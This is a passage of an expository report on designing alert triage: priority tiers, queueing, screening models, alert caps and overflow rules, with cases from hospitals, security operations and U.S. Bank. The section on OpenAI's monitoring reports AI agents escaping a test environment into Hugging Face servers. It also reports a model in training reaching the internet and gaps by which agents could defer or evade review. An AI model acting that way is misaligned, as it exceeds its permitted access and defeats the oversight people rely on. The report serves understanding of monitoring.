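| Minor | Low | Low | Low |

Low confidence can then move a case down a tier, for example when the model estimates the chance of real harm at below 10%. This works only if the model's percentages are roughly right, a property called calibration that a later section covers.

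It matters whether an alert needs both high confidence and high severity to reach the top tier, or only one of them. Korom and colleagues describe red alerts as cases with high probability *or* high severity of harm, and infer that they are likely to be true. That follows for high-probability alerts, but a severe, unlikely problem can also turn an alert red, and most such alerts will be false. Interrupting someone for a 5% chance of a fatal mistake may well be worth it, but it will probably lower the top tier's predictive value.

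Severity labels also depend heavily on who assigns them. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared databases that check for dangerous drug combinations on the same 130 prescriptions. One database found 766 possible interactions and rated 343 of them (45%) as major. Another found 1,172 and rated 64 (5.5%) as major. A hospital that interrupted doctors for every interaction rated major would do so more than five times as often with the first database as with the second.

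Adding context can improve on a fixed priority label. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* collects factors that could change an alert's rank, but the evidence on one of them, the prescriber's experience, is mixed. One team suggested tailoring alerts to experience but warned against switching them off for experts, who also get distracted and forget things. Another found no sign that experienced users accept or ignore different alerts than other users do. Facts about the patient look more useful. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cite a study at several American hospitals in which doctors inappropriately overrode fewer kidney-related alerts when the system tailored them to the context.

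### Why three or four tiers are usual

A new tier is useful only if it calls for a different response, and people have few ways to respond to an alert. They can stop other work to handle it, deal with it soon, or get to it eventually. American certification rules for airliners use the same three levels. A *warning* needs the crew's immediate awareness and immediate action, a *caution* needs immediate awareness and later action, and an *advisory* needs awareness and perhaps later action. Plant guidance also uses three priorities, and some plants add a fourth for a few safety-critical alarms.

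Each extra tier also adds a boundary where two people will label some alerts differently. If a team has five tiers but reviewers handle the middle three identically, it has three tiers in practice, and sorting alerts among the middle three wastes effort.

EEMUA, the industry body behind the plant limits, recommends that about 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The invented example's 129, 24 and 8 follow that split. It is a rule of thumb, like EEMUA's alarm rates, and nobody seems to have tested it for AI alerts. The reason for keeping the high tier small is that a label on 5% of alerts picks out one in 20, while a label on 35% picks out about one in three and leaves the reviewer to do most of the sorting again.

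The Energy Institute puts the actual split in industrial plants at 25% low, 40% medium and 35% high. It gives the same figures for oil and gas, petrochemicals, power and other plants, so they are probably one pooled estimate. Applied to its daily totals, the split gives:

| | Alarms a day | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 144 | 115 | 22 | 7 |
| Oil and gas plants | 1,200 | 300 | 480 | 420 |

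An operator in such a plant would get a high-priority alarm about every three and a half minutes, day and night, instead of seven a day.

### How priority inflation starts

A system can end up with a third of its alarms marked urgent without anyone choosing that share, because each rule usually has its own author. That author can expect blame if a real event arrives marked "low" and goes unread. Marking one more rule "high" does the author no harm, but it adds to the reviewers' load and takes attention away from every other high alert. After an accident, someone upgrades the alert that people missed, and nobody later downgrades it. A vendor may also ship its product with cautious defaults. The Milford Haven refinery, where most alarms were high priority, was an extreme case.

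The share of alerts marked high is the easiest sign to track, but designers should count the alerts that arrive as well as the rules that produce them. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. If an alarm like that is marked high, a plant could have exactly 5% of its rules in the top tier and still swamp its operators with high-priority alarms.

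The other signs are in how reviewers behave. They take as long to open high alerts as medium ones, and they close most high alerts without doing anything urgent. They also start phoning one another about the alerts that are "really" urgent, which means they have created an informal top tier because the official one no longer picks out the urgent alerts.

Priority inflation has more to do with who controls the high-priority label than with technology. It helps to have one person approve every new high-priority rule, to require the rule's author to name the action a reviewer must take within minutes, and to remove the label from rules whose alerts rarely lead to that action. A fixed limit on the top tier, covered in the next section, is a stronger control because it makes rule authors compete for places.

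### When nobody opens the low tier

The queueing model from the capacity section also shows how tiers affect waiting times. The figures below assume that a reviewer finishes the current case, then takes one from the highest tier with cases waiting. The second row also assumes that all the extra cases are low priority.

| Cases a day | Utilisation | Average wait without tiers | High | Medium | Low |
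|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 161 | 75% | about 3 minutes | under 1 minute | under 1 minute | about 3 minutes |
| 205 | 95% | about 29 minutes | under 2 minutes | under 2 minutes | about 34 minutes |

On an ordinary day the tiers hardly matter, because reviewers get to every case quickly. On a busy day they are well worth using, because high-priority cases wait under two minutes instead of 29, while low-priority cases wait only about five minutes longer than they would without tiers.

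This trade-off stops working when cases arrive faster than the team can review them. If three of the six reviewers are away, the other three can handle at most 108 cases a day. They review the 32 high and medium cases first, which leaves time for 76 of the 129 low cases. The other 53 go unread each day, and about three of those are real. If reviewers open the newest cases first, they may never reach the oldest, a problem computer scientists call *starvation*.

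The usual remedy is *ageing*, in which a case's priority rises the longer it waits. A low case that nobody has opened after two working days could move up to medium. Ageing works well after a day or two of overload, since the team catches up and no case waits forever. It fails in a long shortage, because 53 more low cases pass the two-day limit every day. The medium tier fills with old low cases, and new medium cases wait behind them.

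The designer can limit the damage by never letting age alone move a case into the high tier, and by giving old cases a fixed share of the work, such as one review in five. If the shortage lasts, the team will have to leave some low-tier cases unread under any rule. It is better to pick these at random and record how many there are, because the team can then use the cases it does read to estimate how many real ones it is missing.

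Ndichu and colleagues define the *uninvestigated rate* as the share of alerts on which analysts never make a decision. A team should track it separately for each tier. In the example with three reviewers, the overall rate is 33%, but it is zero for high- and medium-priority cases and 41% for low-priority ones.

### Evidence that tiers change behaviour

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared about a year of alerts, 71,350 in all, from two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for dangerous drug combinations. One hospital sorted the alerts by severity and the other showed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the one without.

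Other writers repeat a more dramatic figure. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* recounts that clinicians accepted the most severe alerts 100% of the time with tiers and 34% of the time without. But the hospital with tiers used a *hard stop* for those alerts, which prevented clinicians from going ahead with the order, so the 100% mostly reflects the block. Moderately severe alerts are a fairer test because clinicians could still override them. The acceptance rates for those alerts were again 29% with tiers and 10% without.

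That is a large difference, at a time when clinicians overrode most alerts of this kind. (Alruwaili and colleagues report override rates consistently above 90% in current systems.) Still, Paterno and colleagues compared only two hospitals, which could have differed in staff, patients or habits, and they didn't establish how many of the accepted alerts should have been accepted.

Researchers have tested alarms with tiers of confidence, called *likelihood alarms*, in the laboratory. Unlike a yes/no alarm, a likelihood alarm also shows how probable the danger is, for example by its colour. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people track a target while an automated monitor checked a second display for them. Likelihood alarms helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

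Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded and yes/no alarms directly, again with a second task running. Participants trusted the graded system more, complied with it more, and did better on both tasks. When participants could check the raw data, they judged alerts better with either system. Checking interfered with the second task only when the alarms were yes/no, presumably because people with graded alarms saved their checks for the uncertain cases.

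In Wickens and Colcombe (2007), student pilots flew a simulated tracking task while a display warned them of other aircraft, and three levels of alert worked no better than two. Graded alerts therefore probably help most when people can do something useful with a middle-level alert, such as check it, and have enough time to do so.

Korom and colleagues' study of AI Consult is the largest recent test of a system with tiers. It compared 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians, some with the tool and some without, and independent physicians looked for errors in the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the rest, a difference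 that was not statistically significant.

The study compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show that three colours work better than one. Several of the researchers also work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used. The account of how Penda set the colours is still useful. When red came up too often, clinicians quickly began to ignore alerts. Penda adjusted the threshold for red by giving the model examples, so that missing vital signs always turned an alert red. Gaps in the patient's history usually did not, because the clinics couldn't realistically record complete histories. Testers also found that acknowledging a red pop-up set off another check, which could raise another red pop-up before the clinician had finished typing.

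Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first output was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes. Even 35% of visits is far above EEMUA's 5% of alarms, although the two aren't strictly comparable because each visit includes several checks. A clinician with the patient in the room can often fix the problem on the spot, for instance by taking a missing temperature, and frequent interruptions are easier to justify when the response is quick.

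### Ranking security alerts on five signals

Security tools usually label alerts by severity, and analysts who are short of time use the labels to skim. *Risk-based alerting* instead scores each alert partly by what else is happening on the same machine or account. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in one day could mean an intrusion.

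Security teams have used the method since about 2018 and report large gains, such as a rise in the share of true alerts from 7% to 33%, but these are accounts from single companies. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ran the first systematic test, on eight sets of alerts from five computer environments. They scored every alert on five signals and used the AUROC to measure how well each signal ranked true alerts above false ones:

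| Signal | Idea | Average AUROC alone | Average weight in the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Many different rules firing on one machine within an hour suggest an attack | 0.87 | 44% |
| Accumulation | Many alerts on one machine within a minute suggest an attack | 0.81 | 24% |
| Severity label | The rule's author marked it as serious | 0.72 | 12% |
| Irregular timing | Routine jobs repeat on a schedule and attacks don't | 0.57 | 10% |
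| Rarity | An unusual type of alert is more suspicious | 0.48 | 10% |

The weighted combination scored 0.92 on average. Uetz and colleagues set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven, to keep the test fair. Neither rarity nor irregular timing did better than chance on its own.

The gap between 0.72 and 0.92 is easier to see when a team can read only the top 10% of its alerts. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. The combined score put 43 of the 44 in the top 10%, while the severity label put about 29 there. In another dataset, 51 of 1,819 alerts were true, and the combined score put 50 of them in the top 10%, while the label put fewer than eight there. Severity labels were almost perfect on some datasets and close to useless on others, so a team can't assume its own labels work because another team's do.

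The combined score works best with a delay, because the scores for variety and accumulation use alerts that arrive both before and after the one being scored. With a one-hour window, that means waiting half an hour. When only past alerts were used, the combined score fell from 0.92 to 0.75 on average, barely better than the severity label. Uetz and colleagues call this drop manageable. On three of the datasets, including the one from a real company, the score stayed above 0.95, but on another it fell from nearly perfect to 0.60. A sensible compromise is to page someone at once for the few rules that are serious on their own, and to sort everything else by its combined score half an hour later.

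Only one dataset contained real employees' activity, and even there the researchers staged the attack. Attackers who know the method could spread out their steps so that they never fall within the same window. The study included no human analysts, so the drop in alert fatigue that its title asks about remains a reasonable guess. If a designer groups alerts first, each case has to record the number and types of alerts it contains, because accumulation and variety depend on the repeats that grouping combines.

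### Letting another model look first

Some systems use *staged screening*, which puts another model between the detector and the reviewer. The early stages use little compute and check everything, while the later ones are slower, use more information, and check only what the earlier ones passed on. In the sepsis system COMPOSER-LLM, a language model reads the notes of patients with middling scores before any alert goes out.

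In the invented example, suppose the company keeps the looser threshold, which produces 728 cases a day after grouping, 28 of them real. A screening model reads each account's history, passes on 90% of the real cases and closes 90% of the false ones. Reviewers then get about 25 real cases and 70 false ones, which is more real cases and fewer cases overall than the 21 real cases among 161 they got with the stricter threshold. The gain depends on the screening model having information that the detector lacked. A model given the same data would mostly repeat the detector's mistakes.

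OpenAI screens its own AI agents this way. In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations, roughly seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

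By October the system had grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers before the human response, and NDTV Profit describes what each does:

- Small classifiers called *activation probes* read patterns in the agent's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
- A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception or unauthorised actions.
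- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside records, then decides whether to alert a person.

Some work skips a layer. Training runs for the most advanced models, for example, go straight to the language model. Where there is no fourth stage, the investigating agent can alert staff itself. High-priority security alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. When a model in training found a way onto the internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

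Even after this screening, false alarms limit when alerts can page people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work page people during office hours, and paging is off for the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI does not routinely send outside customers' cases to its own reviewers. Instead, the system can pause the conversation and ask the user to look, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team.

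### Nurses as the screening stage

Hospitals often give the same job to nurses, but they differ in which nurses do it. Kaiser Permanente uses the remote team described in the opening section. At Duke University Hospital, rapid-response nurses watched a dashboard of sepsis scores and phoned the emergency doctors about patients who worried them (Sendak et al., 2020). In San Diego, an earlier version of COMPOSER sent its alert to the patient's own nurse, who decided whether to tell the doctor.

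A remote team keeps false alerts away from the ward and gets a lot of practice at judging alerts, but the hospital has to pay for it and its nurses can't see the patient. A bedside nurse can check the patient straight away at no extra cost, but each false alert interrupts someone who is already busy.

Both arrangements have encouraging results. Escobar and colleagues (2020) used the staggered launch of Kaiser's programme to compare patients whose alerts reached the nurses with similar patients at hospitals where the alerts were not yet live. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower in the first group. In San Diego, Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that deaths in hospital among sepsis patients were 17% lower after the launch than before it. The two studies covered different patients and illnesses, so the figures don't show which arrangement is better. Neither study sent the same alerts straight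 to doctors for comparison, so the nurses' share of the benefit is unknown.

### Misses that move out of sight

The main objection to screening is that it hides mistakes. A case that the model wrongly closes looks finished, whereas a manager can see unread cases pile up when reviewers can't keep up. In the invented example, the screening model closes about 633 cases a day, and about three of them are real. The reviewers' queue would still look better than before, because one in four of the cases in it would be real.

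Each screening stage can also lose real cases, and later stages can't recover them because they never receive a case that an earlier one closed. If three stages each forward 95% of the real cases they receive, only about 86% reach a person. By contrast, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes protections, such as isolated test environments and monitoring, that back one another up if one fails.

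OpenAI's monitoring has had such failures, and in each case reviewers would have seen an ordinary, quiet queue. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research tested the version of the system in use up to July 2026. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the internal coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor skipped certain events. An agent could also put off review indefinitely by continuing to work without handing control back to the user. In July, agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched these monitors on. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the gaps, but it has published no detection rates.

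The objection justifies checking a screening model, but it is a weak reason to do without one. Without screening, the hypothetical team could read 172 of its 728 cases and would find about 7 of the 28 real ones in the queue. With the model, it finds 25, though the 3 it still misses are harder to notice.

The remedy is to send a random sample of the closed cases onwards as if the model had flagged them. OpenAI does this with 5% of the activity that its probes pass as harmless. That sample goes to the next model, which costs little, but misbehaviour that both models overlook would go undetected. Sending a sample to human reviewers avoids this problem but costs much more. In the invented example, 5% of the closed cases is about 32 a day, or more than five hours of reading, and would turn up a missed real case about once a week. The team would need months to learn whether the model's true miss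 rate was 10% or 20%.

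## Capping high-priority alerts

In the invented example, about eight cases reach the high tier on an ordinary day, and each one pages a reviewer, who has to look at it within 15 minutes. Suppose a faulty software update makes 40 alerts qualify as high, and 4 of them are real. If all 40 arrive together, six reviewers spending ten minutes on each case can start only 12 within 15 minutes, even if they drop everything else.

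An *alert cap* is a fixed limit on how many alerts of a given tier reach reviewers in a set period. With a cap of ten a day, ten of the 40 alerts page someone. The other 30 are *overflow*, and the designer has to decide what happens to them.

### How a cap differs from a threshold

A threshold holds alerts to a constant standard, but the number that meet it varies. A cap limits that number by raising the standard when there are too many alerts, so an alert that would page someone on a quiet day may not do so on a busy one. Most systems need a threshold to decide which alerts qualify and a cap to limit how many are sent.

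A threshold that produces the right number of alerts on average can still produce too many on some days. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculated how much human review an automated fraud policy would need on three public sets of transactions. On one of them, reviewers would have had to check 46% of transactions on average, but more than 50% in 41% of the periods. A team staffed to check half the transactions would have fallen behind in those periods.

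*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found the same thing in a simulation of a very large company's computer systems. Canale chose thresholds on three simulated runs, aiming for ten false alerts a day, then applied them to seven new runs. The better methods averaged 8.7 to 11 false alerts a day, but each went over ten in two to four of the seven runs.

A limit on the number of alerts can also guide the choice of threshold. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for intensive care, recommends that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its illustration, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If staff will tolerate two alerts a day, the model can flag at most 1.7% of scores. If they also want one alert in three to be worth acting on, the positive predictive value must be at least 33%.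 A model that can't meet both conditions isn't ready for that unit, even if its AUROC is high.

### Four kinds of cap

The simplest cap is a *first-come quota*. The software counts the high alerts since midnight, passes the first ten and treats the rest as overflow. Each of the 40 alerts has a one-in-four chance of passing, so on average one of the 4 real alerts gets through, and on about 30% of such days none does. A quota that resets at midnight can also pass ten alerts at 11:55 pm and ten more at 12:05 am. The designer can prevent this by counting alerts over the previous 24 hours instead.

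A *token bucket*, which engineers first used to control network traffic, allows short bursts but limits the steady rate. The bucket holds a few tokens, each alert that passes uses one, and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. Suppose the bucket holds three tokens and gains one an hour:

| Time | What happens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Twelve alerts arrive at once. Three pass and nine overflow. | 0 |
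| 9:40 | One alert arrives and overflows. | 0 |
| 10:00 | A new token arrives. | 1 |
| 10:05 | One alert arrives and passes. | 0 |
| 13:00 | No more alerts have come, and the bucket is full again. | 3 |

If each alert uses one token, a token bucket that holds up to three tokens and gains one an hour lets through at most 11 alerts in any eight hours (three stored tokens plus eight new ones). The bucket's capacity should match the number of urgent cases that reviewers can start at the same time, and its refill rate should match the rate they can sustain. A token bucket spreads alerts over the day better than a quota does, but it still doesn't prioritize the alerts most likely to be real.

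*Ranking* passes the highest-scoring alerts in each period. If the 4 real alerts are all in the top ten, all 4 pass. Uetz and colleagues' combined score for security alerts had an average AUROC of 0.92, which means that about 8% of false alerts outscore a typical real one. With 36 false alerts, that is about three, so most of the real alerts would make the top ten. Severity labels alone had an AUROC of 0.72, so about ten false alerts would outscore a typical real one, and many real alerts would miss the top ten. Both figures are probably optimistic here, because alerts already rated high tend to have similar scores.

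Ranking alerts delays their review. Software can't pick the day's ten best alerts until the day is over, but high-tier alerts are supposed to get a first look within 15 minutes. A workable compromise is to hold alerts for five minutes, sort them by score, and use the available tokens for the highest-scoring ones.

The designer can instead use a *moving threshold*, which rises when too many alerts qualify and falls when too few do. To aim for ten alerts a day, the software could set the threshold each hour at the 70th-highest score of the past seven days. It can then decide immediately whether each alert qualifies. But a sudden burst gets through in full because the threshold still reflects the previous week, and the threshold then stays too high for several days. A moving threshold therefore handles slow changes, such as a growing number of users, better than sudden bursts.

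### What ranking leaves out

Even a good ranking can leave out whole categories of threat. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) tested three ranking methods on 74,909 real security alerts that analysts had already judged. The alerts fell into 503 distinct patterns, and each method picked its top 32. About 96% or more of the alerts each method selected were real threats, but two of the methods had no patterns in common, and the other pairs shared less than a tenth.

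A team using one of these methods would see a queue full of real threats, with no sign of the ones another method would have found. Half the alerts in this test were real, so the test was much easier than most queues, but the problem probably applies to harder ones too. One remedy is to fill half of the places with one method and half with another.

The repeated patterns also cause ties, since alerts with the same pattern get the same score. If 30 alerts tie for the last three places, the software should pick three at random, because choosing by arrival time would have the same weakness as a first-come quota.

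Duplicates also waste places. In Canale's simulation, a team opened the ten highest-scoring cases each day. One version of the system created 4.3 cases for every attack it detected, so a single attack could fill nearly half of those places. The team found 46% of attacks with the best method, which linked evidence from related accounts and machines, and 25% with hand-tuned rules.

### Choosing an overflow rule

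The overflow rule matters more than the kind of cap. In the invented example, a first-come quota leaves an average of three of the four real alerts in the overflow, and whether the company catches them depends on what it does with the overflow.

The designer can *demote* the overflow to the top of the medium tier, where a reviewer opens it within four hours. This needs no extra staff, because even with the bad morning the day's total is 193 cases instead of 161, which takes up 89% of the reviewers' time, so they can still read everything. The demoted alerts wait longer, though, and probably get a weaker response. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, a study of prompts about helping patients to stop smoking, found that clinicians were much more responsive to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts that didn't.

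Another choice is to *merge* the overflow into one summary alert. The summary might show that 30 more high-priority alerts have arrived since 9:00, 26 of them from a rule that changed overnight. Reviewers are interrupted once instead of 30 times, and they learn about the burst. A summary works well when the overflow has a single cause, but a real threat can go unnoticed among the other entries. The summary also has to be exempt from the cap, or a full quota would block it.

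*Calling in more reviewers* is the only one of the four rules that adds capacity. It suits possible emergencies that can't wait. But people take time to arrive, they may not know the system, and they will stop answering if most calls are false alarms. A sensible trigger combines a number of alerts with a waiting time, for example more than 15 overflow alerts still unopened after half an hour.

The team can also *pause* whatever it is watching until someone has looked. The company could freeze the 30 accounts, and OpenAI plans something similar for its agents when a critical alert goes unanswered. Pausing stops the harm even if review is slow, and it works best where stopping does little damage and is easy to undo. A hospital can't pause a patient's condition, and shutting down a refinery has dangers of its own. Most of the frozen accounts would also belong to innocent people, and an attacker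 could set off alerts on purpose to shut a service down.

These rules work well together. A reasonable default for the invented company is to demote the overflow and send one summary. If the overflow persists, the company should bring in more people. It should pause only accounts that could do irreversible harm in the meantime.

Whatever the rule, the software must never delete alerts that exceed the cap. Deletion loses real alerts and the record of how many the cap kept from reviewers. If an attack comes to light a month later, investigators will need the alerts that nobody saw at the time.

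Canale compared similar options for detectors that received more events than they could process. Queueing the excess lost no events but put the detectors hours behind. Dropping it missed attacks in proportion to the number of events dropped. Discarding only the least useful 14% of events kept the detection rate, but earlier tests had already shown that those events added nothing measurable, which a review team seldom knows about its excess alerts.

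### How caps fail

An attacker can fill the cap on purpose. With a first-come quota of ten a day, an attacker who triggers ten junk alerts just after midnight would keep their real activity from paging anyone until the next midnight. A token bucket limits the damage, because the attacker has to keep sending junk to use up each new token. Ranking helps more, since the junk has to outscore the real activity. The designer can also limit each account to two of the ten alerts, though an attacker with five accounts could still use all ten.

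Some bursts of alerts are real emergencies. If a coordinated attack produces 25 real alerts in a day, a cap of ten can pass at most 40% of them. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a paper on auditing, calls this kind of limit the *budget ceiling*. If a type of anomaly occurs 336 times, an auditor who checks 100 entries can find at most 30% of the cases, so finding 29% would be close to perfect. Uetz and colleagues also found that a burst on a single machine is good evidence of an attack, so capping it as a nuisance discards a useful signal.

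Reviewers can use the alerts that pass the cap to judge whether a burst is real. Suppose a first-come quota passes ten of the 40 alerts and reviewers find that seven are real. The 30 in the overflow probably include about 21 more real ones, so the team should lift the cap and call for help. On the morning of the faulty update, about one of the ten would be real and the cap could stay. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to lift the cap without asking a manager.

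Teams also compete for places under the cap, which discourages them from marking everything urgent but rewards those who inflate their scores. If fraud, security and child-safety teams share ten places, alerts from one noisy fraud rule could fill them all. The designer could reserve two places for each team and leave four open to any team, along with any reserved places that go unused. Someone outside the three teams should set the scoring scale and lower the scores of rules that keep producing false alerts.

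A cap can hide growing understaffing. If reviewers get ten pages a day whether 12 alerts qualified or 400, their workload looks steady while the overflow grows. In Canale's simulation, one method's share of attacks found within ten false alerts a day fell from 62% to 32% with ten times the people and traffic, yet the analysts' queue would have looked the same. Someone who controls the staffing budget should therefore be told how many alerts overflow and how long they wait.

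### Caps that organisations use

Google limits its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, to two incidents per 12-hour shift. Google's *Being On-Call* explains that an incident takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing it up. Several alerts with the same root cause count as one incident. Google says the typical shift should have no incidents, so that engineers stay under the limit.

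Google's limit is a rule for managers, and software does not block the third page. If a team exceeds it for, say, a quarter, the managers have to reduce the load, for example by fixing badly configured monitoring or lending the team an experienced engineer. In extreme cases, the engineers can "give back the pager", and the developers who built the service answer its alerts until it improves. Noisy alerts then go to the people best placed to fix them. Google credits its approach to on-call work with reliable services and a sustainable workload, but it doesn't compare teams with and without the limit.

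Google also warns against too little work, because engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the systems. A very low cap could have the same effect on reviewers.

Kaiser Permanente limits alert volume in its hospitals by alerting remote nurses when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8% (Escobar et al., 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). This produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 175 patients on its wards would get about five a day. At that threshold, the system misses about half of the patients who deteriorate (its hit rate is 49%).

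Kaiser appears to have matched the alert rate to what nurses can handle, although the 2020 paper doesn't say that it chose the threshold that way. The clearest evidence comes from *Piloting electronic medical record–based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals* (2016), which reports that the team in the earlier two-hospital trial issued alerts only every six hours, partly because of limited resources and alert fatigue. One hospital averaged two alerts a day and the other four. When Kaiser expanded the programme, it added the remote nurses to read the results, which allowed it to move to hourly scores.

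The lower death rate under the programme doesn't show that this alert rate was the right one. Escobar and colleagues could not rule out that a wider change in the hospitals' culture caused the improvement.

Process plants try to limit alarm floods but have no cap in the sense used here, so the eleventh alarm in ten minutes still sounds. The ISA-18.2 standard sets a target for the alarm system to be in flood less than about 1% of the time, and engineers try to meet it with rules that hide alarms in known situations. The ethylene-plant test suggests that such rules will bring only modest gains.

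According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, alarms that a plant relies on to prevent a major accident are "highly managed alarms", which need extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing. Some are credited with cutting accident risk by more than a factor of ten, provided that the operator responds. Such alarms should bypass any cap, because holding one back would remove that protection. The list of exempt alarms has to stay short, or teams will compete to get theirs on it.

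### No trial has tested different caps

No published trial appears to have given reviewers different caps and compared what they caught. The closest evidence is in *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, which reports a trial of whether heart-failure patients should drink less. The trial used pop-up alerts to ask hospital doctors to enrol patients, and a change to its protocol cut the median number of alerts per patient from 12 to six.

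Patients who did enrol had triggered a median of two alerts beforehand, so the later repeats probably recruited few people. But only 23 of 145 eligible admissions led to enrolment, and the trial assigned patients to treatments without assigning doctors to different alert limits. The study of stop-smoking prompts suggests a maximum of two or three prompts per visit, but it didn't test a maximum. The evidence for any particular cap therefore comes from simulations, workload calculations and the experience of organisations such as Google.

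### U.S. Bank and the case against caps

The main objection to caps is that an organisation should act on every warning it has. If a system flagged a dangerous account and nobody reviewed it, the victim will not accept a daily cap as an excuse. An American bank paid large penalties for using caps to avoid its duty to act on warnings.

US law requires banks to monitor transactions according to risk and report suspicious ones. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, describes how U.S. Bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts a month from at least 2009 until 2014. The bank capped alerts from the six rules that raised the most. An employee wrote that the number of alerts reviewed was based increasingly "solely on staffing levels". As late as 2012, the bank had 30 investigators for more than $340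 billion in assets.

The bank knew that its caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity. Its staff regularly reviewed a sample of the alerts just below the limits, and in November 2011 they concluded that on average half of the sampled alerts had led to a suspicious-activity report. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank instead ended the testing in April 2012.

A 90-day rule made things worse. Once an account had triggered an alert, it couldn't trigger another for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. This de-duplication window had no way to reopen a case, and a review of only three monitoring rules found that it had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating. When the bank later re-examined its transactions, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, it found that suppressing alerts had kept it from reporting $318 million in suspicious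 activity. It filed 1,528 reports late.

The penalties from four American authorities totaled $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

This case is a serious challenge to any design that starts from review capacity. Regulators objected to the bank fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, and its own regulator had warned it against this several times.

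The objection has good replies, though they don't remove it entirely. Raising an alert doesn't mean anyone reads it. In June 2013, U.S. Bank's monitoring of wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, and staff reviewed fewer than 100. Without a cap, an overloaded team still leaves alerts unread, and nobody has chosen which ones. A cap on pages is also different from a cap on review. U.S. Bank's excess alerts never reached an investigator, whereas the invented company's demoted alerts are reviewed within four hours.

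An organisation can judge whether a limit is defensible by testing the alerts just below it, as U.S. Bank did. Half of the alerts just below the bank's limits deserved a report, whereas only 1.2% of the cases just below the stricter threshold in the invented example are real. Where the next alert has an even chance of being real, the organisation needs more reviewers, and a cap can only be a stopgap while it hires them.

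A company that demotes its overflow and never reads it is in the same position as U.S. Bank. To answer the objection, it has to set a deadline for reviewing the overflow, keep sampling the alerts that the cap and threshold leave out, and add staff or fix the detector when the overflow persists.

Liability can also be a reason to show fewer alerts, because an organisation that sends staff hundreds of alerts they don't have time to read builds up a record of ignored warnings. Kaiser's lawyers and managers worried that once a risk score appeared in a patient's chart, ignoring it could expose a doctor to a malpractice claim or the organisation to liability. Kaiser's leadership allowed the pilot only if clinicians had training and a protocol for responding.

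### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

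Neither article mentions caps or sets a maximum number of alerts, but the requirement that oversight be effective still seems relevant. Six people who receive 1,040 alerts a day and can read at most 216 would struggle to show that they oversee the system effectively. A cap could help them do so, but it would work against the same article if it kept them from noticing that the system had gone wrong. Courts have not yet settled which caps are acceptable.

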